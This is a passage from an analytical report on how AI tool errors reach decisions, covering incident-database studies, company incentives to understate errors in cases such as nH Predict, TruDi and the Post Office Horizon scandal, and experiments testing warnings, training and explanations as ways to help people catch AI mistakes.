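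A judge's order takes effect at once, before the people best placed to spot an error in it have seen it, whereas a lawyer's brief goes to an opponent and a judge before it affects anyone.

### Workplace incidents and the design of the tool

A collection of cases can also suggest which features of a tool tend to cause trouble. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, looked for such features in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. They used GPT-5 to identify workplace incidents and found 286 among 1,256.

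They then asked 202 workers and 197 AI developers what an AI tool should be like for particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as whether a tool for drafting a legal case should be practical or imaginative. An incident counted as the result of a mismatch if the tool had shown the opposite of the trait that workers preferred and the preferred trait would probably have prevented the incident. For example, a chatbot that invents a precedent is being imaginative when the lawyer wanted it to be practical.

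The researchers could match 214 of the incidents to tasks in their survey, and 179 of these met both conditions. They report this as 83% and conclude that small design choices cause most workplace incidents. In 74% of the mismatched tasks, the developers in the survey preferred the trait that had caused the problem, often because they valued speed and efficiency more than workers did.

The 83% figure probably overstates the role of design. In many of the mismatches, workers wanted a tool that was "precise" and got one that was "basic". Almost any wrong output looks imprecise once a newspaper has reported it, so this mismatch may describe the error without explaining it. The study also has no comparison group. Tools that caused no incident may have had just as many mismatches, in which case mismatches would not help predict incidents. And the developers who answered the survey did not build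 the tools in the news, so their preferences are only indirect evidence of why those tools were designed as they were.

GPT-5's sorting of the incidents is also less certain than it seems. Its agreement with the researchers' labels on 100 incidents was initially 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then revised the instructions to address the mistakes they saw, and agreement rose to 0.85. But they measured the new score on the same 100 incidents, so the model may have done worse on the other 1,156.

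The study's more modest claim, that a tool can suit its developers' priorities but not its users' needs, is plausible. The Baltimore alert shows how a small design choice can have large consequences. The system sent the alert and its cancellation as separate text messages, so a person looking closely at one could miss the other. None of the 12 trait pairs would describe that fault well. Investigators found it by asking the principal what had happened.

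### Why cases cannot give an error rate

A single well-documented case can prove that something happens. The Baltimore case shows that an error can still do harm after a reviewer has caught it. The West Midlands case shows that a fact invented by AI can pass through a police force and reach Parliament while the head of the force denies in good faith that it came from AI.

Case reports cannot show how often people base decisions on AI errors, because an error is reported only if someone discovers it and makes it public. UNC Law Library points out that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and only those that a court chose to write about.

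Some kinds of error are also much more likely to be discovered than others, so case collections can mislead in the same way as the survey of the two offices. If people find 80% of invented citations but only 1% of wrong AI summaries, case reports will contain far more invented citations than wrong summaries, even if wrong summaries are ten times as common.

Real collections of AI errors probably overrepresent the ones that are easy to find. By December 2025, Charlotin had found 690 court cases involving essentially one kind of error. The AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI incident since 2013, had 1,256 incidents in November 2025. Courts publish their decisions and Charlotin searches them, but no one searches office email for wrong summaries. The West Midlands case shows the same pattern on a small scale. The invented match became famous because anyone could check a football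 result, but it took interviews with Dutch commanders to establish what was wrong with the more damaging claims about Amsterdam. Some errors are fully exposed only when the people they harmed go to court, as happened with the Horizon prosecutions.

Researchers could fairly easily measure how often legal briefs contain invented citations by drawing 1,000 briefs at random and looking up every case cited. This would not show how many of the invented citations came from AI.

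Cases can also mislead people about what to change, because they usually become public after a bad outcome. In Baltimore the reviewers were right and the principal's call did harm, which suggests that fewer people should receive alerts. If the reviewers had wrongly cancelled an alert about a real gun, the same call might have saved lives, and an inquiry might have recommended sending alerts to more people. The school system could get better evidence by counting in its own records how often someone reports a cancelled alert to the police, and how often that person is right.

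## Company incentives to understate errors

After a false alarm in Baltimore County, school officials said that the gun-detection software had worked as intended. The chief constable of West Midlands Police at first denied that his force used AI. A company that sells an AI tool, or saves money by using one, has more to lose by admitting errors than these public bodies, which were not selling anything. It also usually knows more about the errors than outsiders do. Whether it has reason to understate them depends largely on who bears the harm from the errors and what its customers can find out.

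### Who pays for an error

Suppose a company sells a hospital a triage tool for $200,000 a year, and the tool's errors do $1 million of harm a year, mostly to patients. The company could halve that harm by spending another $300,000 a year. This would prevent $500,000 of harm a year, so the improvement is worth making. But the company would lose $300,000 a year on it unless the hospital paid more for a better tool or someone made the company pay for the harm.

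The hospital might pay more for a more accurate tool if it could detect the difference. But it would have to test each tool on nearly 4,000 patients, and establish the right answer for every patient, to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one. A company that publishes its 2% error rate also risks losing the sale to a rival that publishes nothing, because publishing an error rate can look worse than not publishing one.

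Competition can lead companies to publish their error rates if buyers trust the figures and every company measures the same thing. The standard economic argument is that sensible buyers should take silence as a bad sign, so the company with the best tool will publish its error rate to stand out, then the second best will, and so on until only the worst stay silent. But companies often choose their own tests and definitions, as Epic did with its first sepsis model. A company can also avoid producing a bad figure by never measuring its tool's errors at customers' sites.

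Contracts can reduce the seller's share of the loss further. Software contracts commonly cap what the seller owes, often at a year's fees, and many make the customer responsible for checking the output. With a cap of $200,000, a hospital that lost a $2 million claim over a missed emergency could recover at most a tenth of its loss from the seller. These terms are defensible because the hospital decides how many nurses work at the triage desk and how long they have for each patient. But that defense holds only if checking catches most errors, which the experiments with planted errors give little reason to expect. The cap binds only those who signed the contract, so an injured patient may still be able to sue the maker.

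### The person who takes the blame

The human reviewer can become a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. The tianpan.co blog post *The Accountability Transfer Problem* explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the rest of the car. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the person closest to the failure can absorb the blame and protect the organisation, even if that person had little control over the system's design.

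The triage nurse could easily end up in this position. The contract makes the hospital responsible for checking, the hospital's rules let her change the level, and the record shows that she accepted level 4. An investigator who stops there will call it a nursing error. The maker then doesn't have to count the error as a failure in its statistics, and the hospital can retrain one nurse without asking whether a minute per patient is enough time to check.

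Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) describes a dispute of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. It told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm in the 16 cases, that some of the others involved problems with displaying data, and that no patient was harmed. Medtronic may well be right about user confusion, since people do misread screens, but the display is also part of the product. A company has fewer product faults to explain if it attributes incidents to its users.

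### When errors save the user money

The maker of a tool and the organisation that uses it can have different interests. A hospital gains nothing when its triage tool misses an emergency, but a health insurer can gain when a tool underestimates how much care a patient needs, because the insurer then pays for less.

An insurer could end up with a tool whose errors mostly favour the insurer, without anyone planning it or lying. Suppose a tool predicts how long patients will need in a nursing home, and 100 of its predictions are too long and 100 too short. The predictions that are too long cost the insurer money, so it investigates them and corrects 80. It learns about the ones that are too short only when patients complain, and corrects 10. That leaves 20 errors in the patients' favour and 90 in the insurer's.

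Public records can show whether companies behave as these incentives encourage them to, but some records prove more than others. In a complaint, one side states what it hopes to prove. In a settlement, a company promises to do something, often without admitting fault, and no judge decides whether the accusation was true. Courts and public inquiries make findings after hearing the evidence.

### Advertised accuracy: Pieces and Workado

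Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. If the rate was per summary, that would mean fewer than 54 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries.

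Hospitals would find it very hard to check such a claim. A hospital that read 1,000 summaries and found no severe errors could rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised rate. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. The result would also depend on what counts as severe.

In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the state called the advertised rate "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" its law on deceptive trade practices. Pieces must clearly explain what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor support them. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the agreement imposed none, according to Privacy World's *Texas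 Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Despite that title, the settlement did not establish that the claims were false.

In the settlement, Pieces denied any violation. It told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. The public still doesn't know the true hallucination rate. The agreement runs for five years, until 2029, although the attorney general could end it on request after the first year.

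Workado sells a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and it claimed more than 98% accuracy. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for that claim. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the model behind the tool had been trained or fine-tuned only for academic writing, but customers submitted marketing copy. In testing, it correctly classified about 53% of non-academic AI-generated text. At that rate, it would mistake about 47 of every 100 such texts for human writing, while the advertised accuracy implied fewer than 2.

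The FTC finalized its order in August 2025 by a 3-0 vote. For 20 years, Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work unless it has reliable evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement. None of the order's nine provisions requires a payment. The FTC's announcements contain no reply from Workado, and because the company settled, no court tested the 53% figure.

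The FTC also did not have to prove that Workado knew about the tool's poor results. It alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported, and a company can make such a claim out of carelessness. Workado's marketing staff may have assumed that a good result on academic text held for all text. The incentive still matters then, because a company has little reason to question a figure that helps it sell.

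### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private insurance plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, some need weeks in a skilled nursing facility. A tool called nH Predict estimates how long by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients. Its developer, naviHealth, began managing such care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in 2020, so the tool's developer and its user now belong to the same group.

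Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care, knew the tool had a 90% error rate, and relied on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. *When Faulty AI Falls Into the Wrong Hands* (Jang, 2025) considers the case notable because earlier research dealt with unintended bias, while these patients accuse an insurer of using a faulty model on purpose.

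Both percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The complaint states "upon information and belief" that patients win more than 90% of appeals, meaning the plaintiffs believe it but do not yet claim to have proof. The 0.2% comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health-policy organisation KFF, gives more relevant figures. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals to approve care in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. These figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and many kinds of care, so they do not measure nH Predict either.

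| Out of 1,000 denials | Using the complaint's percentages | All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | about 2 | 93 |
| Appealed and upheld | about 0 | 22 |
| Never appealed | 998 | 885 |

A reversal rate doesn't measure how often denials are wrong overall, because people probably appeal when they have a strong case. If every reversed denial in the last column was wrong and every upheld one was right, the insurers made between 93 and 978 wrong denials in every 1,000, depending on how many of the 885 that nobody appealed were wrong. This is the selective labels problem again. A reversal also doesn't prove that the first decision was unreasonable, since the patient's doctor may have sent in new evidence.

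An insurer could profit from wrong denials if few patients appeal and win. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 stays that would have cost $10,000 each, and 115 patients appeal and win. It pays $1.15 million for their care and avoids paying $8.85 million for the rest. This ignores the cost of appeals, lawsuits and lost customers, but those costs would have to be large to cancel the gain.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes any decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. The company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not deny it. It says that only its roughly 122 doctors can deny care, and that they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

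The same memorandum shows how the tool could still affect a decision. Coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a stay, although they have the final say on the timing. At each review, a coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a doctor, who may refuse them. If the tool predicts too short a stay, the first review could come too early, and the patient could face a denial sooner. How often this happens depends on how freely coordinators depart from the prediction. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news organisation STAT reported that managers had set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the predictions.

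tianpan.co's blog post treats the 90% error rate as a fact and states that the company blamed the AI when patients sued. In court UnitedHealth argues the opposite, that human doctors made every denial. That defence fits Elish's idea better than the blog's version does, because it places responsibility for any wrong denial on the doctors who signed it. It may also be true.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. In the remaining contract claims, the patients allege that UnitedHealth broke the promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

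In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many internal records. Its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers documents on the tool's design goals, the savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, the evaluation of its care coordinators, and its internal AI Review Board. The order also cites an October 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That finding does not show how many of the added denials were wrong. naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the algorithm may not have caused the increase.

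The court left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also refused to order UnitedHealth to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, because it was not persuaded they were relevant to a contract claim. The patients could therefore win without anyone establishing how accurate nH Predict is.

The case is still far from trial. On 10 August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar claims over prices filed with a regulator. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients, who want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, asked the court to refuse. They have until 31 December to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), ordered that the case be ready for trial by December 2027.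 A similar lawsuit accuses another insurer, Humana, of using nH Predict to deny care. A judge dismissed part of that case in August 2025 and let part continue, according to BenefitsPRO (2025).

### Injuries and the TruDi system

TruDi shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then owned by Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the software. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before that, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over about the next four years, the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

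Reports per year rose about ninefold, but Reuters gives no count of operations. The increase would be strong evidence against the AI if surgeons had used TruDi equally often in both periods. If they used it nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and it warns that the reports alone cannot establish what caused an injury.

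Two patients in Texas, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023, and both are suing. Fernihough alleges in her lawsuit that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the product "as a marketing tool", that the surgeon had warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave that warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

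The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not independent evidence about the software. He was also a paid consultant to Acclarent and received more than $550,000 from 2014 to 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer told Reuters he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Such payments are common for surgeons who help develop devices and do not prove wrongdoing, but they mean that an expert well placed to notice a product's faults may have a financial tie to its seller.

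Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Both lawsuits were ongoing when Reuters published its report.

### The Post Office and Horizon

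The best-documented case of an organisation hiding software errors is that of the British Post Office and Horizon, an accounting system that did not use AI. The Post Office introduced Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in the late 1990s. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, entered their sales and counted their cash, and Horizon calculated what each branch should hold. When a branch had less than that, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them.

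Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. Many subpostmasters later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem, which made it hard for them to recognise a fault that affected many branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon's figures. There were only 90 such convictions in the previous 11 years, according to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025), and most of those also came after Horizon's first use in 1996.

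Staff at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about some of the faults in Horizon. Notes from a 2010 meeting between the two organisations about one bug emerged in later litigation. In them, staff warned that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if the bug became widely known, and that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed the system's figures. The notes are direct evidence of motive because they show staff discussing what the organisation would lose if people found out.

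The Post Office kept defending Horizon for years. In 2015 it dismissed Second Sight, the forensic accountants it had hired to investigate, and it spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the subpostmasters' convictions in May 2024. A police investigation continues, and in 2026 the solicitors' regulator referred the Post Office's former top lawyer to a disciplinary tribunal for allegedly failing to cooperate when the public inquiry asked for oral evidence.

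The incentives match those described for AI tools. Fujitsu had a large contract to protect. The Post Office, which used the software, collected money from subpostmasters when it showed a false shortfall, and each admission of an error would have cast doubt on earlier convictions. The Post Office is state-owned, so organisations without private shareholders can have these incentives too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions another public-sector example, the cover-up of a bug in the courts service's IT that caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or appear lost.

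### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office objected to this rule and, according to the Law Gazette, "got its way" in 1997, when the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing it. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

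A subpostmaster who blamed Horizon had to produce some evidence of a fault. Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults, and the Post Office was usually both the prosecutor and the supposed victim. It had a legal duty to disclose evidence that would help the defence, but doing so would have damaged its own case.

It is hard to tell how much harm the presumption did by itself, because the law changed at about the time Horizon was spreading to branches across the country. In a January 2025 press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice attributed the wrongful convictions to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and added that no change to the presumption could stop someone from misleading a court. This is true, but under the old rule the Post Office would have had to argue in each trial that Horizon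 was reliable, which would have given the defence something specific to challenge.

The ministry opened a 12-week call for evidence on reform on 21 January 2025. According to PLC Magazine, it proposed that the presumption, perhaps in revised form, should still cover material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, but not evidence that software generates, including the output of AI. The ministry also warned that requiring proof for every device could slow trials. In September 2026 its page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) was still headed "Closed call for evidence", and the presumption appears to remain in place.

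For AI, proof that the software worked properly may not be enough. Experts could check Horizon's totals against the transactions, but a trained model can run as its developers intended and still be wrong about the person on trial. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the ministry, proposed requiring prosecutors to prove reliability and courts to scrutinize complex probabilistic systems more closely than simple regulated devices. The most useful evidence would then be the system's error rate on cases like the defendant's.

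### Reasons to be open about errors

Companies also have reasons to find and admit errors. A company whose tool keeps failing in front of customers risks losing them, and large buyers can run their own tests. University of Michigan researchers, for example, tested Epic's first sepsis model, which Epic later improved. But many hospitals had already adopted that model, and a small clinic cannot run a test that large.

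Makers of medical devices do sometimes acknowledge faults publicly. Reuters cites research that linked 60 AI devices authorised by the FDA to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 43% came less than a year after the device was authorised, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Medtronic warns on its website and in its product literature that its AI can misclassify real abnormal heart rhythms.

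AI laboratories publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran on a new model, and some of these include error rates. OpenAI published poor results for o4-mini on short factual questions, but it showed them next to a newer model's much lower error rate, which also advertised an improvement. A laboratory that publishes error rates gives up some of the advantage it gets from benchmarks that reward guessing. But it still chooses which tests to report, and a hospital cannot use results on general trivia questions to work out how often a summary of a patient's record will be wrong.

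Regulators can force companies to publish information they would rather not disclose. American health insurers must now report how often they refuse to approve care in advance and how often patients win on appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* found that the totals are not broken down by service, so they cannot reveal a problem limited to nursing-home stays. Still, patients who learn that most appeals succeed have more reason to appeal, which makes wrong denials less profitable.

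Regulators also have limits. Pieces and Workado had to change how they advertise, but neither paid a fine in its settlement, so another company might decide that an exaggerated claim is worth the risk. The FDA does not require companies to test most AI devices on patients before selling them. Agency insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A health department spokesperson said that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and is still recruiting experts.

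The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to fix errors before they hurt someone, but it can also discourage the company from measuring them. Careful measurement creates documents that a court may order the company to hand over, as UnitedHealth now must with the records of its AI Review Board, so a cautious lawyer might advise against measuring at all. Courts can counter this by also holding companies responsible for what they should have known. Fernihough argues in her lawsuit that Acclarent "knew or should have known" of the problems she alleges.

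### Evidence of motive

Showing that a company understated errors for money requires evidence that its published claim was wrong, that people in the company knew this, and that they kept quiet to protect its income. The records do not establish all three for any of the four AI tools. The best evidence of a wrong claim is the FTC's figure of 53% for Workado's detector, but the FTC did not have to show what the company knew. The lawsuits over nH Predict and TruDi allege both knowledge and a financial motive, which the companies deny. Only the Horizon case has produced internal documents, court findings and an official statement that people deliberately withheld evidence.

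These case reports cannot show how common understatement is, because nobody has a reason to investigate an honest company and a company that hides its errors well leaves no public record. Given the incentives, it is reasonable to expect some understatement where buyers cannot test a tool and the losses fall on others, but accusing a particular company requires evidence about that company.

The documents that UnitedHealth must hand over could provide such evidence. If its review board compared nH Predict's estimates with how long patients needed care, found the estimates too short and left them uncorrected to save money, the patients would have strong evidence of motive. If the board found errors in both directions and corrected them equally, the company's account would be much more believable. If it never made the comparison, the patients would still have to explain how UnitedHealth could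 have known about a 90% error rate.

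## Trials of ways to help people catch errors

A hospital that buys a triage tool usually cannot fix the model, but it can change how nurses use the tool. It could warn them about errors, train them, show them explanations of the tool's advice, or have them choose a triage level before they see the one the tool recommends. Any of these might stop nurses from following wrong advice, but might also slow them down or make them reject correct advice.

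Rejecting correct advice matters most with an accurate tool, because nearly all of its advice is correct. Tool B, in the earlier example, made 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and reviewers missed 16 of them. A remedy that cut the number missed to 8 would prevent 8 mistakes, but if it also led reviewers to replace 1% of the 980 correct outputs with wrong ones, it would cause about 10 new mistakes.

### Warnings

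People can read a warning in seconds. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested warnings in three experiments with a simulated medical task. Participants, who were not doctors, looked at images of tissue and decided whether each patient had an invented disease. To decide, they only had to judge whether there were more dark cells or light cells.

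A supposed AI labelled the first 60 samples. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. The researchers then switched the AI off and had participants classify 25 more samples alone, to test whether they had picked up the AI's mistake as a habit.

In the first experiment, one group of students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, a second group read that 80% were correct, and a third group read neither statement. The second experiment, with 198 people online, used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated the second with 243 new people and added a group that never saw the AI's advice. The table shows how often participants misclassified the mix of colours that the AI got wrong.

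| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors after AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Told neither | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Never had AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. In the first experiment, students told the AI was "20% wrong" did significantly better than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the AI phase. Vicente and Matute recommend that developers state a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy. In their data, the "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but the difference was not significant.

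The warnings may have had a lasting effect. After the AI was turned off, people who had read about its errors made fewer mistakes than the unwarned group in all three experiments, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points, but the evidence is firm only for the second. In the third, Vicente and Matute point out that the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had AI advice, while the warned group did not. This is a weak argument for a lasting effect, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

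Even without a warning, most participants realized that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was 19.3%, close to the true 16.7%. They still followed the AI on about a third of the samples it got wrong, and a general warning would not have identified those samples.

The experiments also could not show what harm a warning might do. Warned participants did about as well as the others when the AI was right, but the task was so easy that someone who ignored the AI completely would have done well too. On a harder task, distrust can make performance worse. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, from the TRR 318 research centre at Paderborn University, describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice that grew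 worse over time. Urging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

In the belief-updating model, a general warning lowers the weight people give to all of the AI's advice, right or wrong. That could help people with automation bias. But the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment already gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved, so such a warning would have made them underweight it even more.

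### Training

Training could do more than a warning if it taught people where a tool tends to fail and how to check it. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a very short version on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half spent around four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it. The others read only a short introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles while seeing ChatGPT's answers, four of which were wrong.

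Students who had read the longer text followed 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% for the others. With so few students, that difference could easily be due to chance. They rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% for the others, a statistically significant difference. If both differences held for a tool that is right nine times in ten, then out of every 1,000 answers, those who had read the longer text would follow 7 fewer wrong ones and reject about 160 more correct ones.

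Students who rejected a wrong answer often could not find the right one on their own, so scepticism alone did not protect them. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times but found the right answer only 22 times, little better than guessing among the four remaining options.

Earlier trials had better results. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 study in which people over-relied on a model less after reading a short text about how it does worse on unfamiliar data. They also cite a 2023 study in which a five-minute lesson made people better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust the simulated systems used in such experiments differently from a language model.

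A longer course seemed to help in a later French study. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. In the workshop, pupils were taught why language models make mistakes, and they practised judging answers and improving their questions. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

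Pupils who attended the workshop used 51.5% of the incomplete questions unchanged, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they did use one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The workshop seems to have made pupils better at judging suggested questions as well as more sceptical of them. In the other group, pupils did worse when they replaced a good suggested question with their own than when they kept it, but workshop pupils did no worse. However, the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test.

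The two studies measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Two hours of practice in checking plausibly teaches more than four minutes of reading, but the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors even after 20 hours of training.

Training can also teach people when not to ask a chatbot. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults a short animation or a set of images about using ChatGPT for health questions. Both reduced people's stated intention to use it in riskier situations. The trial measured intentions, so it cannot show whether people would notice a wrong answer.

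### Explanations

Many tools show reasons with their output, as the triage tool did when it listed normal vital signs and no known conditions. Designers hope a reviewer will notice a bad reason and reject the conclusion.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, found little evidence that showing clinicians what influenced a model's prediction helps them catch its errors. In the trial, 457 American clinicians used written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose the cause of patients' acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI, and it fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

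A language model's written explanation might be easier to judge than a highlighted image. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with at least one scan per case. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

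| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Correct diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges arise because the researchers counted cases with a correct explanation separately from cases with a wrong one.

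Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. They did better overall with the reasoning partly because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, and partly because they accepted more of its correct diagnoses.

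The researchers tried two ways to separate the effect of the format from the model's accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when they adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Step-by-step reasoning may well be the best of the three formats, but the trial gives little reason to think it protects people from errors.

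The list of five diagnoses did worst at this. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. GPT-4 also got different cases wrong in each format. Some of those cases may have been harder for the radiologists too, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

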